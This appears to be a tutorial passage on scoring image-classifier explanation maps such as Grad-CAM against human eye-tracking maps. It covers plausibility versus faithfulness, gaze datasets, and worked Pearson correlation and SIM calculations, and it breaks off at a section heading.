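# Scoring saliency-map explanations against human gaze: Pearson correlation, SIM and what agreement with human attention shows

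## Explanation maps, gaze maps and what plausibility means

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. It gives no reasons for its scores. An explanation map is an attempt to supply them with a grid of values over the picture, each estimating how much that place contributed to the model's output. Software usually shows the grid as colours over the picture, from blue for the least important places to red for the most important. A method that produces such maps is called an explainer. Many explainers exist, and they can give quite different maps for the same picture and model, so people need a way to grade them. One way is to compare each map with a record of where people looked in the same picture.

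*Bridging Human and Model Attention* by Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) defines an explainer as a function $\Phi$ that takes a model $f$, an image $x$ and a category $c$ and returns a map $S = \Phi(f, x, c)$, where $S(u)$ is a signed number for the contribution of location $u$ to the evidence for $c$. The map depends on the category, so a photograph of a cat beside a dog has one map for "cat" and another for "dog". By default, researchers use the category the model predicted, whether or not it is correct. The function takes no input about a human viewer, which matters when its maps are compared with eye-tracking data.

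The best-known explainer is probably Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional networks, which pass a picture through layer after layer of small learned filters. The last of these layers outputs a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each responding to some kind of pattern and still keeping track of where in the picture the pattern occurred. Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the category's score $y^c$ is to each cell of each grid, averages those sensitivities over the $Z$ cells of a grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

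$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For VGG-16, a standard network of the time, a Grad-CAM map has only 14 by 14 cells. Interpolation stretches the map to the size of the picture, so it looks like soft blobs.

### Two kinds of saliency map

Researchers also call an explanation map a saliency map, which confuses newcomers because vision science already used that term for a prediction of where people will look. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, describe how that field checks its predictions. For their benchmark, 39 people looked freely at each of 300 photographs for two seconds while an eye tracker logged their fixations, the short periods in which the eye rests on one place. Blurring the fixations and adding them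 up gives a smooth gaze density map. A good saliency map resembles this gaze map, and the comparison involves no classifier. In explainable AI, a saliency map is meant to show what a model used, whether or not people would look there.

One early experiment happens to put both kinds side by side. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, studied networks that answer questions about pictures. They gave crowd workers a blurred picture and a question, and had them sharpen with the mouse whatever parts they needed to see. They then compared the resulting human attention maps with the networks' internal attention weights, which many people read as a kind of explanation. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put all places in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The best network reached 0.264. A vision-science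 saliency model, built to predict free viewing and given no question at all, reached 0.497, against 0.623 between one person and another. So the map that agreed better with people contained no information whatever about how the network got its answers. (Much of its lead came from the habit of looking at the middle of a picture. After Das and colleagues dropped the human maps that correlated positively with a central blob, the saliency model fell to -0.063 and the best network to 0.114.)

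Explainability researchers took their scores from vision science along with the name. The two that matter most are the Pearson correlation (CC, or PCC in some papers) and SIM. CC measures the linear relation between two maps pixel by pixel and runs from -1 to 1. SIM measures how far the maps overlap once each has been scaled to sum to 1, and runs from 0 to 1. Vision scientists had borrowed both from other fields, and Bylinskii and colleagues trace CC to statistics and SIM to image matching and retrieval. According to *3D Video Quality Assessment* (2018), Judd and colleagues were the first to use SIM to compare a saliency map with a fixation map. Explainability researchers have left both scores more or less unchanged. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), for example, applies CC, SIM and three other scores to the attention maps of a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture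 as a sequence of patches) and describes them as standard in the eye-tracking literature.

The eye-tracking literature uses Pearson correlation and SIM to grade predictions of gaze, so a low score there means a bad prediction. A low score for an explanation map can mean either that the map is wrong about the model or that it correctly shows the model using something people ignore. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) mentions one such model, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the presence of snow.

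### Plausibility and faithfulness

The terms plausibility and faithfulness come from work on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They criticize many researchers for conflating the two, or for testing one without saying which. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about it somewhere.

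Their example of the first without the second is a hypothetical system that highlights words to show which ones mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights do indicate a correct answer. Yet none of the highlights reflects what the model used. The case is contrived, but it shows that even a measured benefit to users is not evidence of faithfulness.

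An explanation needs to be faithful to the network if it is to reveal a fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Its accuracy on test pictures was only 82%. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned to sort by gender. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. People look at faces too, so the maps that exposed the fault would quite possibly have scored well against human gaze, but they were useful because they were roughly right about the network.

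The terminology is still not standardized, so readers have to check what each author means. Stefani and colleagues say they measure the "fidelity" of model maps to human gaze. Jacovi and Goldberg's term for this is plausibility, while "fidelity" elsewhere usually means how accurately an explanation reflects the model.

Some researchers measure plausibility by asking people for ratings. In the Grad-CAM study, 54 crowd workers saw explanations from two networks that had both classified a picture correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from -2 to 2. They favoured the more accurate network by an average of 1.27 with a sharpened variant of Grad-CAM and 1.00 with an older explainer. Other researchers ask people to mark regions. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) builds human masks from points that survey participants chose in each picture, and selects the explainer whose mask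 is closest to the human one. It does not assess faithfulness, on the ground that the explainers' original publications have already established it. That seems generous, since the evidence in the Grad-CAM paper, for instance, is a rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM maps and maps of how much the score changes when a patch of the picture is covered. This correlation is higher than those of the rival methods, but still low.

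Gaze is an attractive measure because viewers do not have to introspect about what mattered to them, and a single recording can be used to grade any number of explainers. However, it is further from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of plausibility than it looks. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) describes plausibility as alignment with human intuition and treats gaze as a proxy for human interpretability. But the people in a gaze study never see an explanation map. They look at the bare picture, and the experimenter infers that a map resembling their gaze would seem sensible to them. That may well be true for most pictures, but a person might be entirely convinced by a map that marks one telling detail and ignores the face they spent half their time looking at. It therefore helps when a study collects more than one kind of evidence. Romy Müller and colleagues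 had participants classify image fragments chosen using eye movements, manual selections or explainers, and recorded reaction times, errors and ratings. They started from the view that automated and human-centred measures of an explanation's quality may diverge.

### Where grading by gaze came from

Much of the current practice goes back to a group at the University of Bordeaux. In *Multi Layered Feature Explanation Method for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bourroux, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2022) presented MLFEM, an explainer that extends the group's earlier Feature Explanation Method (FEM). FEM picks out unusually strong activity in a network's last convolutional layer, and MLFEM does the same at many layers. The group compared MLFEM's maps with gaze density maps and reported a closer match than for FEM or other popular explainers.

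Bourroux and colleagues were not quite the first to propose the method, even in Bordeaux, although the group's 2025 paper credits them with it. In 2021, Ayyar and colleagues had already used SIM and CC to score eight explainers on 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, for which other researchers had recorded the gaze of people trying to identify the architectural style. FEM scored highest on SIM (0.600) and Grad-CAM on CC (0.397). Both produce coarse maps enlarged from the last layer, and gaze density maps are also smooth, so this shared smoothness may explain some of their lead. A few months earlier, Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues at Aalborg University had used an eye tracker to test how closely their own explainer matched non-experts' fixations on natural images (*Visual Explanation of Black-Box Model*, 2021). If mouse-drawn maps count, the Grad-CAM paper made an even earlier comparison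 in 2016, reporting a rank correlation of 0.136 between Grad-CAM and the human attention maps of Das and colleagues.

The Bordeaux researchers gave two different reasons for comparing explanations with gaze, and these support different conclusions. In 2021, Ayyar and colleagues held that the final goal of an explanation is to increase a user's trust in the system. They cited a finding that nonsensical explanations can damage that trust, and concluded that a higher correlation with gaze means stronger trust in the explainer. That is a claim about plausibility, and a reasonable guess, though they did not measure anyone's trust. In *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022) used the same two scores but made a stronger claim. They argued that when the classifier is right, a good explainer should mark the area that attracted human attention, because deep networks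 are biologically inspired and are supposed to imitate the human brain in making decisions. If that premise held, agreement with gaze would also be evidence of faithfulness.

Zhukov and colleagues also hoped eventually to do without gaze data. They suppose that an explainer that scores well on pictures with gaze data will also be good on pictures without it. They also looked for a substitute score that needs no human reference, and tried stability, measured by a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the explanation map per unit of change in the picture. They distorted 50 pictures in various ways and correlated this constant with SIM. The pictures came from SALICON, a dataset that records mouse movements in place of gaze. For pictures that the network still classified correctly, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.78 under random noise, depending on the explainer, but only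 0.20 to 0.30 under changes of brightness.

They read the higher figures as consensus between the two measures. This reading is odd, because a large Lipschitz constant means an unstable explainer, so a positive correlation means that less stable explainers match gaze better. Both numbers may just fall as the distortion grows. Either way, the result is weak support for leaving out the human data, and later work has kept it in. Stefani and colleagues compare maps with gaze on photographs of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They deliberately keep gaze out of the training of their classifiers, so that any agreement does not come from training on gaze.

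### The steps in order

Anyone who sets out to grade an explainer against gaze has to do four things.

1. Obtain gaze data for pictures that the model can classify, from a public dataset or a new recording, and find out what the viewers were doing when they looked.
2. Prepare the explanation map and the gaze density map so that they are comparable, which means at least the same size and a decision about negative values, and then compute CC and SIM for each picture.
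3. Read the score against something. A CC of 0.4 means little until one knows what a second group of viewers would get on the same pictures, and what a plain blob in the middle of the frame would get.
4. Decide what the score shows: whether it speaks only to the map's plausibility, or whether there is other evidence that would let it bear on the model.

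## Choosing or recording the human gaze data

An eye tracker records the screen coordinates of where the eye is pointing, 60 times a second on some devices and more than a thousand on others. Researchers select, smooth and add up these measurements in different ways to make a gaze density map, so a downloaded map depends on their choices. It also depends on the task the viewers were given, which probably matters more.

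### From eye positions to a map

The eye jumps quickly from one fixation to the next, so software can detect fixations by the eye's speed. For the bird photographs that Stefani and colleagues use, the software counted a fixation whenever the eye moved more slowly than a set threshold, and recorded the position and duration of each one.

Researchers then discard some fixations. Bylinskii and colleagues drop the first one because it mostly shows where people were looking before the picture appeared. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas during scene classification*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) also drop fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds, fixations outside the picture, and all data from unusually slow responses. In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) addressed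 the first-fixation problem by putting the starting cross outside the picture, so viewers had to choose where in the picture to look first.

Each remaining fixation gets a Gaussian bump. If observer $o$ made fixation $k$ at position $p_{ok}$, the value of the map at location $u$ is

$$G(u) = \sum_{o}\sum_{k} w_{ok}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert u - p_{ok}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the bumps and $w_{ok}$ the weight of the fixation. Qi and colleagues give every fixation a weight of 1. Stefani and colleagues use maps with weights for duration, as do Müller and colleagues, which means that people who look for longer have more influence on the result. Müller and colleagues also tried giving each participant an equal share, and it made no noteworthy difference. Finally, the map needs a common scale. Zhukov and colleagues divide it by its maximum, so that the highest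 point is 1.

The blur accounts for two kinds of uncertainty. People see sharply only in a small area around the fixation point, which falls on the fovea at the centre of the retina, and the tracker can be off by a substantial fraction of a degree. Bylinskii and colleagues therefore follow the common practice of setting $\sigma$ to one degree of visual angle. They add that blurring helps when there are few observers, because it fills in places where more observers would probably have looked. They warn that the choice of $\sigma$ can change scores significantly.

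### One degree in pixels

Software needs $\sigma$ in pixels, and the conversion depends on the screen and on how far away people sat. At a viewing distance $d$, one degree covers $2d\tan(0.5^\circ)$ of the screen. The viewers of Qi and colleagues sat 600 mm from a screen that was 255 mm and 1,024 pixels wide, so for them one degree came to

$$2 \times 600 \times \tan 0.5^\circ \approx 10.5\ \text{mm}, \qquad 10.5 \times \frac{1024}{255} \approx 42\ \text{pixels}$$

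One degree of visual angle is about 35 pixels in MIT300, the benchmark of 300 photographs that Bylinskii and colleagues use. It is 30 pixels in a set of driving scenes, according to *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Copying a pixel value from one paper into another is therefore a mistake.

Qi and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 21 pixels, which is half a degree. Liu and colleagues reuse their recordings and describe the same 21 pixels as one degree. This is probably a slip, because the screen size and viewing distance they report imply half a degree. Half a degree also seems a reasonable choice. A Gaussian has 86% of its weight within $2\sigma$ of its centre, so a $\sigma$ of half a degree puts most of the weight in a circle two degrees across, roughly the width that Müller and colleagues give for foveal vision.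 With a $\sigma$ of one degree, the circle would be four degrees across.

The blur also has to shrink when the map does. Qi and colleagues note in a footnote that they resized all pictures to 217 by 217 pixels before generating the maps. The 21 pixels equal half a degree at the size people saw, but on the smaller grid half a degree is only about 10 pixels.

### What the viewers were doing

Qi and colleagues recorded people's gaze during both classification and explanation. There is reason to compare an explanation map with either, because it marks what contributed to a classification and is also supposed to explain it. In the classification task, 62 people saw 160 pictures from 20 categories, such as lions, harps and pizzas, and named each one aloud as soon as they recognized it. In the explanation task, the same people saw the same pictures next to the correct label and typed out why the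 label fitted. They were told to imagine a reader who did not know the category, such as a very young child.

To compare gaze in the two tasks, Qi and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to each person's fixations on each picture, describing them as a set of regions and the probabilities of moving between those regions. Clustering these models gave two styles of looking, a focused one with small regions and an explorative one with large regions. People were much more explorative when explaining than when naming, with a very large standardized difference of 1.53. A person's style in one task did not predict their style in the other (the correlation was 0.16 and not significant). Researchers therefore can't get explanation gaze from a naming experiment by selecting particular participants.

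Qi and colleagues suggest that naming a picture takes only enough information to decide, whereas a good explanation covers everything relevant. Time may also have contributed, since people named a picture in about a second but could type an explanation for as long as they liked. The explanation gaze seems the better reference for grading plausibility, because plausibility means how convincing something is as an explanation. Explainers' maps were also more similar to the explanation gaze than to the naming gaze.

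Researchers must also choose whose explanation gaze to use. Yang, Zheng and colleagues, in *HSI* (2022), built a benchmark from the same recordings but kept only the 47 explorative viewers out of 62, because two data scientists had rated their explanations higher. Qi and colleagues report a second test, in which other people read the explanations without the pictures and guessed the category. They guessed correctly 63% of the time from the focused viewers' explanations and 53% from the explorative viewers', so by that measure the benchmark excludes the group that explained better.

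Free viewing differs from both tasks. In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues had 20 people look freely at the 160 pictures for five seconds each, then explain the labels in a later session. Gaze was more focused during explanation (a standardized difference of 1.12), and during free viewing people looked more often at things unrelated to the labelled object. Together with the result of Qi and colleagues, this suggests that gaze is most focused when people name an object, less focused when they explain a label, and least focused when they have no task.

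Gaze can also be recorded during a search task. Liu and colleagues asked people to find every car, truck and bus in a driving scene and to press the space bar when they had finished. A searcher's gaze has to cover all the targets, and usually some empty road where a car might have been. This makes it a sensible reference for an object detector, which locates every object of certain kinds, but a poor one for a classifier that outputs a single label.

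### Can free viewing stand in for recognition?

Free-viewing data are the most plentiful, and Zhukov and colleagues argue that they can serve as the ground truth for recognition problems because the viewer's task matters little there. On their account, visual properties of the picture drive attention only in the first moments. Once viewers have made sense of the scene, they look at meaningful objects, as they would if they had to recognize something.

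The first half of this fits the vision research that Müller and colleagues review, which indicates that people look at meaningful places even when they do not stand out visually. The weak step is the inference that people who look at objects will look at the labelled object in particular. An explanation map is specific to one category, but the SALICON pictures that Zhukov and colleagues use often show objects from several. Someone freely viewing a picture of a cluttered desk may well spend most of the time looking at a family photograph when the category is "keyboard". In a pilot study, Yang and colleagues found a clear difference even for pictures with a single kind of object in the foreground.

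The argument is stronger where one conspicuous object defines the category. Müller and colleagues had 25 people sort 60 pictures into six categories by pressing keys. In the first round people looked wherever they liked, and in the second the researchers told them to look at the areas that mattered most for their decision. For lighthouses and windmills, this instruction had little effect on how well gaze matched Grad-CAM's maps. For offices and dining rooms, spontaneous gaze matched worst. For deserts and wheat fields, the match was equally low whatever people did. Neither round was free viewing, so the study supports Zhukov and colleagues only indirectly. Still, it suggests that the task matters least for pictures of a single object and more for rooms full of objects.

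### The datasets in use

Most published comparisons use a handful of datasets. The table also includes three smaller sets from the experiments above.

| Pictures | Viewers and task | Device |
|---|---|---|
| SALICON: 20,000 everyday scenes | several people per picture, free viewing | computer mouse |
| MexCulture: 284 buildings | people identifying the architectural style | eye tracker |
| Birds: 11,788 photographs, 200 species | 25 non-experts, comparing two species and then classifying one picture within 3 seconds | eye tracker, 1,200 Hz |
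| Chest X-rays: 1,083 | one radiologist, reading without the patient's history | eye tracker, 60 Hz |
| Faces: 120 | 20 people, free viewing for 3 seconds | eye tracker, 300 Hz |
| Single objects: 160 | 62 people, naming and then explaining | eye tracker |
| Driving scenes: 320 | 49 people for one half and 27 for the other, searching for vehicles | eye tracker |
| Objects, rooms and landscapes: 60 | 25 people, sorting into six categories | eye tracker, 1,000 Hz |

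SALICON is the only one of these datasets that is both large and varied. It can serve as a rough reference for what people find interesting in a busy scene and as training data for models that predict gaze, but it cannot show what people need to see to recognize a particular object.

Ayyar and colleagues scored explainers on 284 building photographs from MexCulture. The task is closely matched between people and model, because both have to tell architectural styles apart. The whole dataset has 20,000 pictures in four classes (colonial, prehispanic, modern and other), but gaze data are public only for those 284. They are enough to compare explainers on buildings, but are little help with pictures in which the object is small or appears with competing objects.

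The bird data are useful for testing whether an explainer picks out fine detail, since the viewers had just studied two similar species and knew what to look for. But they knew only what separated those two, and Stefani and colleagues point out that novices' gaze depends on the pair they saw. If two birds differed only at the throat, people would look at the throat, while the classifier had to distinguish 198 other species as well. An ornithologist might look at a different part of the bird.

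The X-ray maps show where one experienced radiologist looked, and such expert data is hard to get. But with only one reader, we can't measure how well two readers agree, so there is no human baseline for a model's score. Radiologists also inspect healthy tissue to rule out problems, so even a normal X-ray yields a full gaze map. That may be why human and model maps agreed better on abnormal X-rays than on normal ones in earlier work that Müller and colleagues cite.

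The face data come mostly from Western adults between 19 and 24, who looked at happy, sad and neutral faces without having to name the expression. The data are a fair reference for how such people look at faces, but a weaker one for what distinguishes one emotion from another, especially since the classifier that Stefani and colleagues test has to tell seven expressions apart. Because of these differences in viewers, devices and procedures, Stefani and colleagues regard gaze maps as comparable within a dataset but not across datasets. An explainer that scores 0.5 on birds and 0.3 on X-rays does not necessarily work better on birds.

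If no existing dataset fits, recording a new one may be less work than it sounds. A session in Müller and colleagues' experiment took about 45 minutes, including practice and three rounds with all 60 pictures. They recruited 28 people and lost data from three of them because of hardware problems.

### Substitutes for eye tracking

SALICON's viewers used a mouse to move a sharp window over an otherwise degraded picture, and each map combined the paths of several people. The method scales well because it needs no special hardware. People move a mouse more slowly and deliberately than their eyes, so the data probably miss quick glances. Yang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how far such data are from the gaze of people explaining a label. They trained a model on SALICON alone and compared its predictions with their own eye-tracking maps, obtaining a CC of 0.73 and a SIM of 0.60.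 The shortfall from perfect agreement combines the difference between mouse and eye, the difference between tasks and the model's own errors, so it doesn't measure the effect of the mouse alone.

Another option is to ask people directly which areas matter. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, gave 10 people a tablet and a stylus and had them outline, in each of 100 pictures, the area most important for recognizing the object, or the part without which they could not recognize it. Adding the 10 outlines gives a graded map. Mohseni and Ragan also trimmed the outlines to the exact contours of the shapes to remove hand jitter, which brings the reference closer to covering the whole object and nothing else.

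They did not compare their maps with gaze, but other studies have compared outlines with gaze. In the third round of their experiment, Müller and colleagues had people draw a polygon around the relevant area. For lighthouses, people drew around the lighthouse and left out most of the surroundings, although they had also looked at boats. For offices, some drew around a computer screen and others around almost the entire room. Qi and colleagues made a more formal comparison and found that outlines of the objects resembled explanation gaze more closely than Grad-CAM's maps did, and about as closely as those of RISE, an explainer that hides random parts of the picture and records how the model's score changes. So an outline is a decent stand-in for gaze when the picture shows one clear object, but for a landscape it is hard to say what people should draw.

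The third substitute is a model that imitates gaze. The human saliency imitator of Yang and colleagues takes a picture and a label and predicts where people would look while explaining that label. They first trained it on SALICON, using recorded object outlines to match fixations to objects. They then trained it on their 160 pictures with real gaze from people explaining labels. On pictures held out from this second stage, its maps reached a CC of 0.88 and a SIM of 0.76 against real gaze. Yang and colleagues used it to produce reference maps for 1,000 pictures that had no gaze data.

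The imitator's high scores come from pictures much like those in training, with the same 20 categories. The label contributed almost nothing, since a version without it scored 0.875, against 0.882 with it. Each picture had one main object, so the label was hardly needed, and the result does not show that the imitator can pick out the right object in a crowded scene. The comparison may also be circular. The imitator processes pictures with a network from the same family (ResNet) as the classifier that Yang and colleagues went on to explain, so an explanation map could score well against the imitator partly because similar networks respond to similar things.

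### Looking at a place and using it

Müller and colleagues give several reasons why even perfect recordings of the right task would not show exactly what people used. People grasp the general meaning of a scene at a glance, without moving their eyes, so they can categorize it using the whole picture while the gaze map shows one or two spots. Later fixations may come after the decision. In Müller and colleagues' own experiment, participants might have been looking around while they tried to remember which key to press. Some fixations are good guesses that turned out wrong, such as a look at the place where the object would normally be. Others have little to do with the task, because people look at faces almost by reflex and tend to look at the middle of a picture.

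Low values are also a problem because they mean different things in the two maps. In a gaze map, a low value means that people did not examine the place closely. A convolutional network processes every part of the picture, so a low value in its explanation map means that the place did not contribute to the decision. Qi and colleagues point out that people gather evidence one fixation at a time, while a network can take in everything at once. The two maps may therefore differ even when the person and the network rely on the same features.

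Asking people what they used does not solve this, since they may not know. Müller and colleagues suspect that someone who draws around all the sand in a desert needed much less of it to recognize the desert, and that someone who draws around a small patch has picked it more or less at random. A better test is to give other people only the marked areas and see how they do. According to Müller and colleagues, Das and colleagues ran a similar test in a pilot study for their maps of attention during question answering. They collected maps under three versions of the sharpening task and checked which maps best helped new participants answer the questions. The most helpful maps came from workers who saw only the blurred picture but already knew the answer.

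## Computing the Pearson correlation and SIM

Both scores compare an explanation map with a gaze density map cell by cell, ignoring the distance between cells. If an explainer marks a spot just beside the place people looked at, without overlapping it, the map scores about as badly as if it had marked the far corner. The blur in the gaze map makes CC and SIM somewhat tolerant of near misses. Bylinskii and colleagues also analyse the earth mover's distance, which does use distance. It measures the least work needed to rearrange the values of one map to match the other, and is much slower to compute.

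Neither score depends on where a cell is, so a picture with four regions is enough to show how both behave. Suppose the gaze density map gives these regions the values (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), meaning that half of people's gaze fell on the first region.

### The Pearson correlation

Write $S_i$ for the value of the explanation map in cell $i$, $G_i$ for the value of the gaze density map there, and $\bar S$ and $\bar G$ for the averages of the two maps over all cells. Then

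$$\mathrm{CC}(S,G) = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(G_i-\bar G)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (G_i-\bar G)^2}}$$

A cell raises the numerator when both maps are above their averages there or both are below, and lowers it when one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps the result between -1 and 1.

Multiplying the explanation map by a positive number $a$ and adding $b$ to every cell does not change CC. The average becomes $a\bar S + b$, so each deviation changes from $S_i-\bar S$ to $a(S_i-\bar S)$. The $b$ cancels in the subtraction, and the $a$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. CC is therefore the same whether a map is scaled from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, and whether or not its lowest value is zero.

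A flat map has no deviations from its mean, so the denominator is zero and CC is undefined. This can happen with Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero and so produces a map of zeros when every value is negative. Numerical software usually returns "not a number" for such a picture, and a routine that skips these entries when averaging will drop the explainer's worst failures without warning. Stefani and colleagues treat 0/0 as 0, which gives an all-zero map a CC of 0. Either treatment is defensible if the researcher reports how many pictures it affected.

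There is another way to write CC that makes it easier to compare with SIM. Standardize each map by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and call the results $z^S$ and $z^G$. With $T$ cells,

$$\mathrm{CC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i z^S_i z^G_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2T}\sum_i \big(z^S_i - z^G_i\big)^2$$

So CC is a squared distance between the standardized maps, reversed so that higher is better. Because squaring gives large differences extra weight, a few strong peaks can largely determine the score.

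### SIM

SIM starts by dividing each map by its own sum:

$$P_i = \frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}, \qquad Q_i = \frac{G_i}{\sum_j G_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SIM} = \sum_i \min(P_i, Q_i)$$

Both maps now sum to 1, and we can think of each as one unit of mass that the explainer or the viewers have distributed over the picture. SIM is the amount of mass that the two distributions have in common. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half their absolute difference, so

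$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_i + Q_i - |P_i - Q_i|\big) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, use this identity to compare the two scores. CC depends on squared differences between standardized maps, and SIM depends on absolute differences between maps that each sum to 1. A SIM of 0.70 means that 30% of the explanation map's mass would have to move for the two maps to match.

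Some papers give SIM as the sum of minima without saying that both maps must first sum to 1. Zhukov and colleagues leave out this requirement and describe their gaze maps as divided by the maximum. They also say that SIM compares the maps as distributions, so their code may well include the missing step, but a reader who programs the printed formula will get meaningless scores. For example, dividing the four-region gaze map by its maximum gives (1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and doing the same to a flat map gives (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum of the minima is 2.0, the same score a perfect copy of the gaze map would get. On a grid with 200,000 cells, this mistake can give a score in the thousands, which is easy to notice. It is harder to notice if someone then divides by the number of cells to bring the score below 1.

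### Four regions by hand

The average of the gaze map (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.25, its deviations are (0.25, 0.05, -0.15, -0.15), and the squares of these sum to 0.11. Now take an explanation map that puts everything on the first region, (1, 0, 0, 0). Its deviations are (0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25), with squares that sum to 0.75. Multiplying the two sets of deviations region by region and adding up gives 0.1875 - 0.0125 + 0.0375 + 0.0375 = 0.25, so

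$$\mathrm{CC} = \frac{0.25}{\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.87, \qquad \mathrm{SIM} = 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.50$$

The same arithmetic for three other maps gives the following.

| Explanation map | Description | CC | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | flat | undefined | 0.70 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | everything on the first region | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), before rescaling | the same map with 0.5 added everywhere | 0.87 | 0.87 |
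| (0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.27) | nearly flat, in reverse order | -0.995 | 0.66 |

The flat map contains no information about the picture, yet its SIM of 0.70 is higher than the 0.50 of the map that correctly marks the most-viewed region. The last map also has a higher SIM than that map, even though it gives the least importance to the region people looked at most and its CC is -0.995, close to the minimum of -1.

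Adding 0.5 to every value does not change which region the explainer ranks first or how far it leads the others. CC stays the same, but SIM rises from 0.50 to 0.87 because, after rescaling, the map has some mass in every region where the gaze map does. For this map, 0.5 is the best constant. Larger constants flatten the map further, and SIM falls back towards 0.70. Someone could therefore raise an explainer's SIM by tuning the constant, without learning anything more about the model or about people.

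A saliency map scores well on SIM if it covers all the places people looked, even thinly and in the wrong proportions. The Pearson correlation (CC) is high when the map's highs and lows fall in the right places, whatever its general level.

This bears on a result that Stefani and colleagues report for chest X-rays. They did not compute SIM, but they did compute chi-square similarity, another measure of overlap between maps that sum to 1:

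$$\mathrm{CSS} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{(P_i-Q_i)^2}{P_i+Q_i}$$

One of their models was a Vision Mamba, a network that reads a picture as a sequence of patches and keeps a running summary of them. Its maps, produced by an explainer called MambaLRP, reached an average chi-square similarity of 0.874 with the radiologist's gaze on the test X-rays, but an average CC of -0.011. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the first figure implies that SIM would have averaged at least 0.75. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the map is right about where to look and uninformative only about how strongly. That may be too generous, because a nearly flat map, which doesn't pick out any place, would also give high overlap without correlation if the gaze were spread widely enough. To establish that the explainer had found the right region, they would need to show that a flat map overlaps clearly less with the radiologist's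 gaze.

Spreading a map out helps only up to a point. Kümmerer and colleagues invented a distribution of fixations and drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it. They then scored five maps derived from the same distribution, each designed to do as well as possible on one or two scores. Each map did best on the scores it was designed for and was beaten on others. The best map for CC was approximately the true distribution with the same blur as the gaze maps. The best map for SIM was similar but slightly sparser.

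This is probably because the median minimises absolute differences, whereas the mean minimises squared differences. Most small sets of fixations include none in the places where people seldom look, so the median there is close to zero, and lowering the map's values there raises SIM. Spreading out a map will usually raise SIM if the map is wrong or incomplete, but a map that already has the right distribution scores slightly higher when it is made more concentrated. When Kümmerer and colleagues repeated the comparison with six real models of gaze, using the SIM map in place of the CC map raised SIM by only 0.006 on average. But the five best models on the MIT benchmark were within 0.02 of one another on SIM, so even that gain could change a model's rank by several places.

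### Preparing the two maps

The pipeline of Stefani and colleagues is a good model because they write out every step and say what it does. It has four steps, and both maps go through all of them:

1. Resample the map to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new cells with weighted averages of their neighbours.
2. Set negative values to zero.
3. Subtract the minimum and divide by the range, so that the map runs from 0 to 1.
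4. Divide by the sum.

Not every step matters for both scores.

| Step | Can it change CC? | Can it change SIM? |
|---|---|---|
| Resample to one grid | yes | yes |
| Set negative values to zero | yes, if there are any | yes, if there are any |
| Subtract the minimum | no | yes |
| Divide by the range | no | no, because the division by the sum undoes it |
| Divide by the sum | no | yes, SIM requires it |

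The order of resizing a map and dividing it by its sum also matters. Stefani and colleagues enlarge 14 by 14 Grad-CAM maps to 448 by 448 pixels, which multiplies the number of cells by 1,024 and the sum of the map by roughly as much. If they had divided by the sum before enlarging the maps, they would have had to divide again afterward.

#### One grid

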